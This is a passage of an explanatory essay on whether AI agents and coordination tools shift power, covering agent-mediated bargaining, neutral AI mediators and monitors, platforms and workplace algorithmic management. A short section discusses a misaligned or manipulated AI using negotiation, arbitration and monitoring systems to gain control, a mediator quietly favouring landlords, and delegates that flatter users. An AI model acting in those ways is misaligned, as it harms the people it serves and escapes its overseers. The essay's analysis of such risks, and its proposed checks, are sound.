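*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, presents the most ambitious version of this view. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) as a large population of specialised agents. Each person has an advocate agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them all day.

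One of Krier's examples is a family whose child has asthma. Their advocate tells delivery trucks that the family wants to avoid diesel fumes and sets a price for entering the street. A truck's agent compares that price with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, all the agents on the street drop the price and let her through. Krier would keep money out of some decisions altogether. For questions such as a neighbourhood's character, he suggests agents could also negotiate under rules that give everyone an equal vote.

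Coalitions matter more for bargaining power. Krier describes 10,000 residents who learn that a factory wants to increase its emissions. Their agents almost instantly form a coalition, which he compares to a digital union, and name one price for accepting the pollution. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar possibility for artists and writers, whose agents could negotiate licences with AI developers cheaply enough to make individual deals worthwhile.

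Krier's coalition can demand payment because the factory needs its consent. If the factory already had the right to pollute, the residents would have to raise money to stop it, and a resident who refused to pay would still breathe the cleaner air. Fast agents could ask everyone for a contribution, but they would need another rule to stop people from leaving their neighbours to pay.

### Whether the bargaining club rewards honesty

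Krier expects some people to hold out for absurd prices, so he proposes a voluntary bargaining club. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same clearing price. Krier says honesty is then the best strategy, because overstating the minimum doesn't increase the owner's payment and might prevent the deal.

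Take three owners whose true minimums are £20,000, £30,000 and £50,000, and a developer who would pay up to £210,000 in total. Krier wants a price that every homeowner would accept, so a common price has to match the highest entry. The third owner can then change the result by changing hers:

| Third owner's entry | Each owner receives | Developer pays | Third owner's gain over her minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
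| £50,000 (honest) | £50,000 | £150,000 | £0 |
| £65,000 | £65,000 | £195,000 | £15,000 |
| £75,000 | No deal | £0 | £0 |

Krier's claim holds for an owner whose entry doesn't set the price. The first owner could enter anything up to £50,000 and receive the same amount. The claim fails for the third owner. An honest entry would get her only the least she would accept, so she loses nothing if the deal fails. If she thinks the developer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from £150,000 to £270,000, her best entry is £70,000. This gives her an even chance of gaining £20,000, but the deal fails the other half of the time, when an honest entry would have succeeded. Owners who can't see the other entries also have an incentive to overstate their minimum, though a weaker one, because any of them might turn out to have the highest entry.

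Honesty would be each owner's best strategy if the club instead paid her the developer's limit minus the other two owners' minimums. Her entry would then affect whether the deal went ahead but not how much she received. With these numbers the payments would be £130,000, £140,000 and £160,000, a total of £430,000. Someone would have to cover the £220,000 above the developer's limit.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study projects that need everyone's agreement, where each person's valuation is private and reveals nothing about anyone else's. They prove that, under mild conditions, the probability that a group approves an efficient project falls to zero as the group grows. A coalition of 10,000 would therefore find it harder to agree than three neighbours would. Faster negotiation wouldn't help, because the obstacle is people's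 incentive to misstate what they want.

Each way around the result has a drawback. Krier suggests that people who habitually overbid should lose voting weight or pay a tax on the price they claim. At 5 per cent a year, an owner who claimed £10 million would owe £500,000, which would deter most people. But the third owner would pay only £750 a year for padding her entry by £15,000, so the tax would take twenty years to cancel her gain. The club could instead decide by majority vote, but some members might then receive less than their minimum. It could also use evidence about people's real costs. Residents beside the same road suffer similar noise, so readings from the street would help expose a padded claim, but with some loss of privacy.

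*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar limit when companies automate. It considers a future in which each worker has an AI agent to bargain with the employer, and concludes that these agents couldn't correct the harm that one firm's automation does to other firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten firms gains 9 by automating but costs each of the other nine firms 2. If all ten automate, each gains 9 and loses 18. They would do better if none automated, but each firm gains 9 from automating whatever the others do, so a pact not to automate would be hard to hold together even if negotiating it were free.

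### What Krier leaves to the state

Krier accepts that bargaining needs a starting point, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He would begin with existing legal rights and leave changes to democratic politics. Those starting rights affect who gains, as the £50 payments in the factory example showed, and so does wealth. A poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now, and an advocate that represented him perfectly would still report his low price.

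Krier also discusses what he calls, following the economist Daron Acemoglu, the problem of the "political Coase theorem". People with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later, because no outside enforcer can hold a sovereign to a contract. For example, a government might promise a region a share of the income from a new mine, then keep the money once the mine is running. Krier argues that public records of deals would make such a breach politically damaging, and that automated audits could expose corruption. Both measures depend on people being able to punish a government that breaks its word. They would do little against rulers who no longer needed people's votes, taxes or labour, which is the situation the gradual disempowerment thesis describes.

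Krier's scheme still needs the state to enforce contracts and prohibit some actions outright. If a trucking company agrees to a clean-air fee and then refuses to pay, residents need a court. No one can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen. Krier therefore presents his proposal as a way to make the state leaner without abolishing it.

### Mediators, arbitrators and monitors

Advocates can agree on little if neither side trusts what the other says. To solve this, design sketches from 2026 for AI coordination tools propose neutral systems that can examine private information without passing it on. Four of the sketches directly concern bargaining.

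| Tool | How it would work | Who would run the neutral part |
|---|---|---|
| Automated negotiation | Each side's delegate talks to a mediator, which hears private positions and proposes deals | A trusted third party or, for high stakes, a cryptographically secure system with transparent code |
| AI arbitration | Contracts send disputes to an AI adjudicator, which gathers evidence and can release money from escrow | An arbitration service, with human auditors and courts available on appeal |
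| Confidential monitoring | An AI auditor examines one organisation's records, answers agreed questions and deletes the data | An auditor that both organisations hire |
| Structured transparency | AI compares an institution's internal records with its public claims and reports mismatches | An oversight body or someone acting for it |

Monitoring could help London's ride-hailing drivers, who see the platform's average weekly take rate (its share of fares) but not the rate for each trip. An AI auditor hired jointly by Uber and a drivers' union could check the figures for each trip without revealing what any passenger paid. Uber would have to agree to this or be required to by law. The designers of structured transparency expect that its more ambitious forms may also need legislation. To show the harm secrecy can do, they cite the UK Post Office's Horizon computer system, which led to hundreds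 of wrongful prosecutions.

Running an arbitrator is also a source of power. The designers suggest that AI arbitration could start with online platforms that already handle disputes. That might work for a dispute between a buyer and a seller, but a seller disputing the platform's own fees would have reason to doubt an arbitrator the platform runs.

The designers don't claim that the full versions are ready. High-stakes negotiation needs better security than exists today, and nobody has worked out how to make a delegate serve a person's real interests instead of pleasing them in the short term. The designers also accept that people will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator, as the third homeowner did. In comments on the sketches, one reader worried that people who negotiated for themselves could exaggerate and break promises, while their opponents' verifiable delegates could not.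 An author replied that a delegate could still withhold information, and that it could build a reputation for honesty, which few individuals negotiate often enough to do.

The tools could also strengthen the wrong coalitions. Confidential mediation that helps drivers agree on a minimum fare could help companies fix prices, and the designers warn that it might help a small group plan a coup. They add that wealthy organisations may get the more expensive tools first, while coordination across whole societies lags behind. But they argue that the benefits could be very large, including helping big groups avoid exploitation by small ones, and that someone will probably build the tools anyway with less thought for the risks. They also think some uses, such as openly run group discussions, offer little scope for misuse, but they regard the overall balance as an open question. That balance depends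 partly on timing. Five companies can already send their directors to a meeting, but 10,000 drivers can't all meet, so easier coordination might help the drivers more if everyone got the tools at about the same time. If the companies got them several years earlier, they could use those years to weaken the drivers' position.

### Doing without the platform

AI delegates might help people get better terms from a platform or do without it altogether. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, David Rothschild of Microsoft Research explains how the second might happen. Large platforms owe much of their position to their data, their computing power and how easily people can communicate through them. If consumers and businesses controlled their own data and had agents with enough computing power, the main remaining obstacle to doing without platforms would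 be communication between the agents. Agents that could talk freely in ordinary language might remove most of that obstacle.

Suppose a passenger pays £20 for a trip and the platform keeps £5. The platform matches the passenger with a driver, checks identities, processes payments and handles complaints. If the passenger's delegate could find the driver's delegate directly, and replacing the other services cost £3 per trip, the two people would have £2 to share. Intermediaries that provide those services might survive, but they would have to charge less if delegates could easily switch between them.

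Rothschild warns that platforms could keep their power by restricting which agents may communicate inside their systems. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's own agent can use better data and is easy to set up, but it may steer people towards options that suit the platform. Users can take their own agent elsewhere, though the platform may slow it down or block it. Some platforms have already tried to keep outside agents away through lawsuits, terms of service and instructions to automated visitors.

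These restrictions sometimes have a legitimate basis. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models the costs, such as fraud, privacy leaks and heavier traffic, that agents can create when they use people's accounts. The cost is ρ₀/(1 + ρ₁i), where ρ₀ is the baseline risk, i is investment on the agent's side, and ρ₁ is how effectively that investment reduces risk. With ρ₀ at 20 and ρ₁ at 1, the cost falls from 20 with no investment to 10 when i is 1 and 5 when i is 3. In the same model, the benefit is the product of the user's, the agent's and the platform's contributions, so there is no benefit if the platform contributes nothing. The model therefore describes agents that make platforms more useful and can't be used to test whether agents could replace platforms.

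A middle course is to let agents in and charge them for the costs they cause. Shahidi and colleagues cite a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge agents for each crawl. They also argue that regulators should require interoperability, so that outside agents can work with a platform's systems. Without interoperability, agents could make platforms unnecessary only with the platforms' permission. Rothschild adds that an open market would need its own ways of ensuring quality, trust and safety, because people tolerate closed systems partly for the protection they offer.

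Similar hopes for the internet were largely unmet. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected online search to eliminate price differences for the same goods, which largely didn't happen. Sellers can respond to better search by making prices more confusing. Messages can also become less informative when they take little effort to send. If an agent can apply for a job in two seconds, employers may receive thousands of tailored letters, none of which shows that the applicant wants the job. Platforms might then start charging for applications, which would restore some of the barrier that agents had removed.

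### Unequal agents

If everyone negotiates through software, richer people may buy better negotiators. A reader commenting on Krier's Cosmos Institute essay suggests that agents could differ in intelligence far more than people do, and that someone with a powerful one might deceive the payment system or bribe its enforcers. Krier answers the general concern about inequality by noting that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. He also proposes public agents, similar to public defenders, and vouchers for an agent of one's choice. Shahidi and colleagues note that copying software costs almost nothing, which is a reason to expect low prices. But if an agent bargains better when it uses more computing power, they expect its price to rise with the stakes.

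In the last row of the worker and platform table, the worker gets 25. If a cheap delegate raised the worker's alternative from 10 to 30, the worker would get 35 with equally good agents on both sides. If the platform's agent were better and captured 60 per cent of the gain from agreeing instead of half, the worker would still get 34. The result would be worse if the platform's agent could also hide the alternatives or persuade the worker's agent to accept a bad deal. But having any competent delegate may matter more than having the best one, at least for people who now negotiate alone. Vouchers would do less for the farmer who needs cash, because his disadvantage comes from his poverty and not from his agent.

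### A compromised layer

Even if everyone had an equally good agent, the agents might all depend on systems that someone else could influence. Krier expects competition to protect users, because they would quickly abandon a disloyal agent if switching were very easy. But switching may be hard once an agent has spent five years learning someone's preferences. Krier wants users to control the profile that an agent builds, and it would help if they could move it to a rival. Users would also have to notice the disloyalty. If one mediator handled a million deals a year and tilted each by 50p towards landlords, tenants would lose £500,000 a year, but no single tenant would have much reason to complain.

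A reader commenting on the 2026 design sketches raised a more serious version of this concern, arguing that AI systems that negotiate, arbitrate, monitor compliance and record people's preferences would give a misaligned or manipulated AI a powerful means of control. A co-author agreed that the danger was significant but was more worried, for now, about people manipulating the systems. He reasoned that many of the tools could run on models not much stronger than today's, whereas effective scheming by an AI would require a large increase in capability.

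Another reader asked whether such modest models would still be good enough once much stronger ones existed. The author thought this plausible and suggested running the same task on older, cheaper models and investigating any differences. This could reveal that a new mediator had begun to favour landlords. It would work less well if the old and new models shared a bias, or if a landlord gave both the same forged repair records.

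## The case that ownership and rules decide who gains

The third view of AI coordination systems holds that the software has no tendency of its own to gather power, because it carries out the aims of whoever controls it. On this view, any shift in power is between groups of people. If an AI mediator favours landlords, somebody chose its objective and may be able to change it. Shareholders who own a dispatch system might use it to hold down drivers' pay, while a cooperative might use the same system to raise it, and a new law could change how the system works under either owner.

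### Software as a means of control at work

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) develops this view for the workplace. It reviews research from several disciplines and treats algorithms as the latest in a series of tools that employers have used to get more from people's labour. On assembly lines, machines set the pace of work. After the Second World War, many firms relied more on job descriptions, rules and promotions. The review borrows the idea of "contested terrain" from the economist Richard Edwards, who argued in 1979 that employers keep inventing new forms of control and workers keep resisting them.

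In Edwards's scheme, an employer directs workers, evaluates them, and disciplines them through rewards and punishments. Kellogg and colleagues find two algorithmic methods for each of these three tasks.

| What the employer does | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directs | Recommending, restricting | Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, sends a warning when a worker types "Skype" or "email" in a chat with a client |
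| Evaluates | Recording, rating | Hotel managers use TripAdvisor reviews to judge their staff |
| Disciplines | Replacing, rewarding | Platforms remove workers whose ratings fall too low and give more work to those who accept assignments |

A nineteenth-century foreman could do most of this, but according to the review, algorithms collect much more information, respond immediately, and combine data from customers and managers. They are also harder to understand, and they often replace the manager a worker could have appealed to.

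Employers don't always get the control they want. At one telecommunications company, salespeople received algorithmic recommendations about which customers to approach. The recommendations came without reasons and often contradicted the salespeople's own judgement, so they only pretended to follow them, and the company eventually fired many of them. In a police organisation that adopted crime-prediction software, managers expected intelligence officers to bring police work into line with the predictions. Instead, the officers began directing the police according to their own interpretations. In both organisations, what people did with the predictions depended on who had the power to dismiss others and who relayed the software's predictions to staff.

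The review's best evidence for the third view is a 2018 comparison of three platforms that offered similar small online tasks. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers competed for each task and had to be constantly on call. CloudFactory organised the work more like an assembly line and controlled how much each person processed, which reduced competition and let people choose their hours more freely. Kellogg and colleagues conclude that neither the technology nor the type of work determines how employers use these systems. But the comparison covers only a few companies and can't show whether competition would eventually make the companies alike.

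Kellogg and colleagues also suggest that employers who describe a system as fully automated may be playing down their own part in tuning it. Workers who blame the algorithm then have nobody to confront. But the review's framework assumes that employers hold control, so it can't be used to test whether a system has also gained authority over them.

### Who shares the gains

Whoever controls a technology may have to share the gains from it. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technology raises wages only if it makes an extra worker more valuable to the employer and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. They criticise the belief that technology which makes firms more productive will also raise wages, which they call the productivity bandwagon.

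Suppose ten dispatchers at a taxi firm handle 1,000 bookings a day, and an eleventh would handle another 100. After the firm buys new software, two dispatchers handle 2,000. Output per dispatcher has risen from 100 to 1,000, but a third dispatcher would add almost nothing, so the firm has no reason to compete for one. If the software instead helped each dispatcher handle 150 bookings, an extra dispatcher would add 150 bookings rather than 100, and firms might bid up dispatchers' pay. Even then, if the firm were the only one in town, it could keep most of the gain.

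One of Acemoglu and Johnson's examples is early industrial Britain, where output grew for decades while workers' real wages barely rose and their hours lengthened. They attribute the later improvement partly to technologies that created new work for people and partly to countervailing power, including trade unions and wider voting rights.

This history is less reassuring if employers stop needing workers. A strike hurt a Victorian mill because the mill couldn't spin cotton without its workers, and according to the gradual disempowerment thesis, automation would remove that leverage. Acemoglu and Johnson regard the direction of technology as a choice, so a society could favour tools that keep workers useful, but it would have to do so while workers still had the leverage to insist on it.

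### Slow adoption and continued control

How long people have to make that choice depends on how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect its transformative effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is minor. They argue that developing AI methods, building applications and adopting them each have their own timescale. For example, if a laboratory released a model that could plan hospital rotas, a software company might need a year to turn it into a product. A hospital might then need five more years to change its contracts, train its staff and satisfy its regulator. A better model wouldn't necessarily shorten those five years.

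Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, even with advanced AI. If they are right, software could make many more decisions and its owners could still limit or redirect it. Lawmakers and unions would also have time to respond.

Impressive or disappointing new models are weak evidence about this forecast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that readers who accepted their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a model that exceeded expectations wouldn't refute the thesis. It would be much more direct evidence against the thesis if organisations quickly handed high-stakes decisions to AI and then couldn't take them back.

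A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The effects may be gradual only at first, and controlling AI may require technical breakthroughs. Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee continued control. A hospital could take ten years to hand its rotas to software and still end up with nobody there able to check them.

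### Who controls a hub

International banking offers a longer record of how people have used a coordination layer that was hard to avoid. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies hubs, the points in a network that most traffic passes through. Hubs can form without anyone planning them, because newcomers tend to connect where others already are, and each new member makes the hub more useful to the rest.

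A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

The main financial example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up as a cooperative in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

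In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed data from SWIFT, which found this hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used the data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, prohibited SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Lifting the ban became a priority for Iran in the nuclear negotiations and a key part of the eventual deal. When the United States abandoned that deal in 2018, the EU opposed cutting Iran off again, but SWIFT removed important Iranian institutions under the threat of American sanctions.

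The banks ran SWIFT, but governments determined these uses of it. Farrell and Newman argue that a government needed suitable agencies and laws as well as a hub on its territory, and that the EU's fragmented institutions made it hard for the EU to act alone. The United States could collect data from the internet companies within its borders, but it had no comparable means of making them cut other countries off. Who holds a hub's power therefore depends on who can give its operator orders as well as on who owns it.

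*Weaponized Plumbing* (Pelc, 2023), a review of Farrell and Newman's later book, finds it hard to separate this kind of influence from more conventional power. Some of the apparent American control over SWIFT may come from the size of the American economy. But that economy was just as large when the United States dealt with internet companies, and it couldn't use them in the same way. Farrell and Newman also argue that if Western governments' only option had been to close their own markets, their adversaries could have turned to other financial partners.

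Part of this history supports the accumulation view. Nobody planned SWIFT's dominance, and banks became less likely to leave as more of them joined. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network more widely. This was meant to restrain SWIFT, but it made the network more central because more institutions came to depend on it. The analogy with AI is limited, however, because SWIFT carries instructions that banks have already decided on. It doesn't choose who trades with whom or set the price.

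### The defence of employers and platforms

Software that gives employers more control can also help workers and the people they serve. Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used an algorithm to decide which messages were most urgent. Kellogg and colleagues report that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Putting such messages first helped cut the response time for people at high risk from 120 seconds to 39.

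Consistent rules can protect workers from prejudice and favouritism. On some online labour platforms, clients initially discriminated against workers from poorer countries, but those workers could prove themselves through data on the quality of their work. Another study in the review found that employers who settled disputes through algorithmic systems could come closer to due process than those who relied on personal relationships. Consistent rules help only if they are fair, and a worker with an unusual problem may do better with a sympathetic manager.

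Many people also value the flexibility of platform work. Some Uber drivers felt they had real choices at each stage of the job, although other studies found flexibility alongside low pay, isolation and exhaustion. Platforms can also argue that nobody has to stay, and that a company that treats its users badly will lose them. How far this protects people depends on how much they and the platform would each lose if they left.

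Suppose a courier earns £400 a week, and moving to another app would cost her £1,000 in lost earnings while she built up new ratings. If she expects to work for another 50 weeks, moving pays only if the other app offers at least £20 a week more. Her freedom to leave would limit the gap between the two apps to about £20 a week, so her current platform could still pay her £15 less than its rival. She would also have to notice the difference, which is hard when pay changes from job to job. If every app cut its rates at once, being able to switch wouldn't help her.

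Her departure must also harm the platform. Kellogg and colleagues report that many online labour platforms had three times as many contractors as clients, so they could often do without people who rejected their terms. Workers with specialised skills were in a stronger position.

Some people would gain by leaving only if others came with them. A seller who makes £100 a day on one marketplace might make £120 on a new one if most buyers and sellers moved there, but only £10 if she moved alone. Each seller therefore stays, even if all of them would rather go. Farrell and Newman describe the same problem for anyone who challenges an established network. They expect states to leave once the harm from staying outweighs the benefit. Russia reportedly became interested in building its own payment system after Western threats to cut it off from SWIFT, but a seller can't build her own marketplace.

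The option to leave protects users only if they can see their terms clearly, can easily switch to a better alternative, and are hard to replace. If the alternative is worthwhile only when others use it too, users also need a way to move together.

### Owners who can't check or switch off their systems

This argument assumes that owners control their software. But in an earlier example, a firm accepted £600,000 of losses from its dispatch system's poor decisions because returning to human dispatch would have cost £1 million. If many owners were in that position, ownership would no longer show who made the decisions.

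Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that the printing press and electricity amplified the power of existing groups, whereas some AI systems now wield power in their own right. In contrast, *AI as Social Technology* calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. However, an owner could lose real authority to a system with no motives if the owner could neither judge its decisions nor operate without them.

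The firm in the example may have a cheaper option than switching the software off. Suppose changing the software's objective would cost £100,000 and prevent half of the losses, or £300,000. The firm would end up £200,000 better off with the software still running. Similarly, few businesses could manage without electricity, but they still decide what to use it for.

The firm will pay for the change only if it knows that the decisions are poor. Kellogg and colleagues cite research finding that even computer scientists may be unable to follow how a machine-learning system classifies a case, and that such systems often fail in ways that are hard or impossible to predict. Owners can partly overcome this by checking results. For example, the firm could give a random 5 per cent of bookings to human dispatchers and compare waiting times. A similar check would work badly for a hiring system that rejected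 people who would have become excellent managers ten years later. The comparison with human dispatchers would also fail if the firm no longer employed anyone who could do the work by hand.

If only the software's supplier can correct the errors, power has moved to another company and the third view still holds. The view fails if nobody, including the supplier, can find and correct the errors at an acceptable cost. None of the cases described here clearly meets that condition, but the researchers who studied them weren't looking for it.

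### Observations that would separate the two views

Drivers might lose out under either view when an app takes over dispatch, so falling pay alone can't show which view is right. The views differ more over what happens when a system's owner or rules change.

| What to observe | If ownership and rules decide | If authority accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Similar systems under different owners | Decisions and terms stay different | They become more alike over the years |
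| A new owner or law changes the system's goals | Results change, however long people have used the system | Results change less, the longer people have used it |
| Decisions that harm the owner | The owner finds and corrects them | The owner misses them or puts up with them |
| The cost of returning to human decisions | Depends mainly on contracts and staffing | Rises with use under any owner |

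A good test would follow a drivers' cooperative and a shareholder-owned company that used the same dispatch software for ten years. If their fares, pay and staffing stayed far apart, the third view would gain support. If they became similar, researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a law that applied to both. Repeating the comparison in several countries would help.

SWIFT's history fits the third view's claim about rule changes, because governments could still change who used the hub about four decades after banks set it up.

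## Whether workplace systems take over decisions and keep them

Workplace software is a closer test than SWIFT of whether authority accumulates, because it can determine who works on Saturday, who drives which route and who gets a warning. If the accumulation view is right, we would expect firms to give the software more serious decisions over time, managers to correct it less even when it is wrong, and the decisions to become harder to take back.

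### From a scan to a warning

Algorithmic management is the use of software to allocate, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, and it depends on a steady supply of data about them. For example, a warehouse might give every picker a scanner that logs when and where they pick each item. Scheduling software forecasts demand from past orders. If it forecasts that 4,000 items will leave between two and three o'clock, and an average picker handles 100 an hour, it schedules 40 of the available staff for that hour. During the shift, a second program displays the next item and its shelf on each picker's scanner. Afterwards, a third calculates how many items each person picked per hour and flags anyone below a target of 95.

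One picker handles 740 items in eight hours, or 92.5 an hour, so the software flags her. But the conveyor was stopped for half an hour, and she averaged nearly 99 an hour while it was running. Whether she gets a warning depends on whether a manager can record the stoppage and has time to do so.

A manager could also swap names on the rota, move a picker to another aisle or refuse to issue the warning. But the target of 95 affects more people than any of these corrections, and a shift manager may be unable to change it if head office or the software's supplier controls the setting. A November 2026 commentary in Social Europe argues that employers can embed choices about pay, hours, targets and discipline in a vendor's software, and that these choices, which unions used to negotiate, then start to look like technical necessities. The commentary doesn't measure how often this happens.

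The same score can serve as advice or as a decision. Suppose the software flags 30 people a week and the manager has time to look into ten. If a warning needs her signature, and she signs only what she has checked, at most ten people get one. If warnings go out automatically unless she cancels them within a day, at least 20 people get one without anyone checking their case. She has the formal authority to stop every warning under both rules, but under the second the software has real authority over most of them.

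### How far the software has spread

The highest adoption figures come from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. According to *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 per cent of American managers said that their firm had at least one of 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 per cent, and Japan's figure was 40 per cent. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition, which includes tools that don't use AI and tools that collect data without processing it, so an electronic time clock might count.

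Surveys of workers give much lower figures. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses interviews from 2024 in which employees said whether a computer program monitored their performance, allocated their tasks or determined their hours. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey that the European Commission's research service ran in late 2024 and early 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* summarises the Commission's October 2026 Eurobarometer poll of small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "mid-caps".

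| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Over 6,000 managers in six countries | The firm has at least one of 15 tools | 90% in the US, 79% in four European countries, 40% in Japan |
| Eurofound | Employees in the EU | A program does the task | 19% for monitoring, 18% for tasks, 10% for hours |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | 70,316 people in all 27 EU states | Software allocates working time automatically | 24% of workers |
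| Eurobarometer | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies | The company uses AI or algorithmic management | 42% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose ten firms each employ 100 people, and eight of them use scheduling software for 20 staff each. A survey of managers would put adoption at 80 per cent, and a survey of workers would put it at 16 per cent. Wording also affects the results. The two worker surveys were done at about the same time, but one found that software set the hours of 10 per cent of employees and the other found 24 per cent of workers. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts people whether a program does the task to a large extent or only to some extent, so even the lower figures include partial control.

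Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues estimate that only about 2 per cent of EU workers face every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management in their study, while 39 per cent either use no digital tools at work or face neither practice. By contrast, in a survey described in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters of online platform workers reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens.

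European firms are more willing to let software instruct workers than evaluate them. In the four European countries, 69 per cent of managers told the OECD that their firms used tools to instruct workers, but only 35 per cent said their firms used tools to evaluate workers. Across all six countries, 23 per cent of managers reported tools for rewarding good performance and 14 per cent reported tools for punishing poor performance.

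That gap could mean that European firms have stopped at a limit they are comfortable with, or that they haven't passed it yet. American firms show no such gap, with average adoption of 90 per cent for instruction, monitoring and evaluation alike. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76 per cent of American managers report ten or more of the 15 tools, whereas European firms most often have three to five. So the technology isn't inherently limited to minor decisions. The OECD suggests that regulation, attitudes and talks between employers and workers may explain the lower use of more consequential tools, which would fit the view that rules determine how far these systems take over decisions. On the accumulation view, the United States would be further along the same path. A single survey isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

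### Who gains and loses discretion

Most managers who use these tools don't feel displaced by them. In the OECD survey, 60 per cent said the software had improved their decisions, which the OECD attributes to better information, greater speed and more autonomy for managers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the software may have increased some managers' real authority by turning them from uninformed superiors into informed ones.

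Other answers from the same survey are less reassuring. Among managers who used the tools, 27 per cent reported problems following the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong one. A manager might feel more autonomous because she no longer has to ask her own boss, even if she is approving proposals she can't assess. Self-reported autonomy therefore doesn't show whether managers can judge what they approve.

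The Eurobarometer has a similar limitation. Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* reports that 90 per cent of companies said people take the decisions. It gives 2 per cent as the share of companies with fully automated systems, while The Brussels Times gives 2 per cent as the share of decisions. These shares could be very different. For example, if the 2 per cent of companies with full automation employed half the workforce, automation would reach half of all workers. According to dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026), the poll's definition covers both tools that make decisions and tools that only recommend them, so the 42 per cent figure doesn't separate the two.

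Most of the companies that use these tools called their use limited and experimental, and 49 per cent of those surveyed said they didn't trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. This doesn't fit well with the idea that companies are generally coming to trust these systems, at least among smaller companies. But when companies say that people make the decisions, they are describing formal authority, which may not match what happens in practice. Uber also said that people reviewed its decisions about drivers, but the Amsterdam court found that the reviews were symbolic.

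Workers describe a loss of discretion more clearly than managers do. Using the Commission's survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The association with lost discretion was strongest where software directed how people did tasks and how fast they worked. Eurofound links performance monitoring to exhaustion and work-family conflict, especially in jobs that were already demanding. Automated scheduling seemed to ease these problems slightly in those jobs.

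If managers have gained autonomy while workers have lost it, authority has moved up the hierarchy through the software, as the third view predicts. Differences between countries also support this view. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found losses of autonomy and more intense work almost exclusively in Central and Eastern European member states. Western countries generally showed no effect on job quality. The researchers attribute this difference to labour market institutions, though the two regions also differ in other ways, including the kind of work their factories and offices do.

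None of these surveys tracks the same workplaces over time. If workers have less autonomy at firms that use monitoring software, the software may have reduced it, or strict firms may be more likely to buy the software. *AI and work* describes one OECD paper that covers a longer period, from about 2011 to 2024, but that paper compares occupations by their exposure to AI, not individual workplaces. In the more exposed occupations, monotonous tasks increased less, and rising education appeared to explain some changes in work organisation better than AI did. Data of that kind can't show whether the managers of a particular warehouse have lost control of its rota. The surveys show how common the software is and who reports less freedom, but they can't show that the software's authority has grown with use.

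### Whether people overrule the software

Evidence on whether people overrule workplace systems comes from studies of particular systems, and several of the best concern public services rather than ordinary firms. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled results on software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice. If clinicians working alone would misjudge 20 cases in 100, they would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice, so they would still reject that advice in most cases.

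Polish job centres came much closer to automatic approval. From 2014 they used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each could receive. Staff had the right to change a profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. They had little time for each case, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a profile. Under those conditions the right to overrule the software had very little effect, although the low rate of changes doesn't show how many profiles were wrong.

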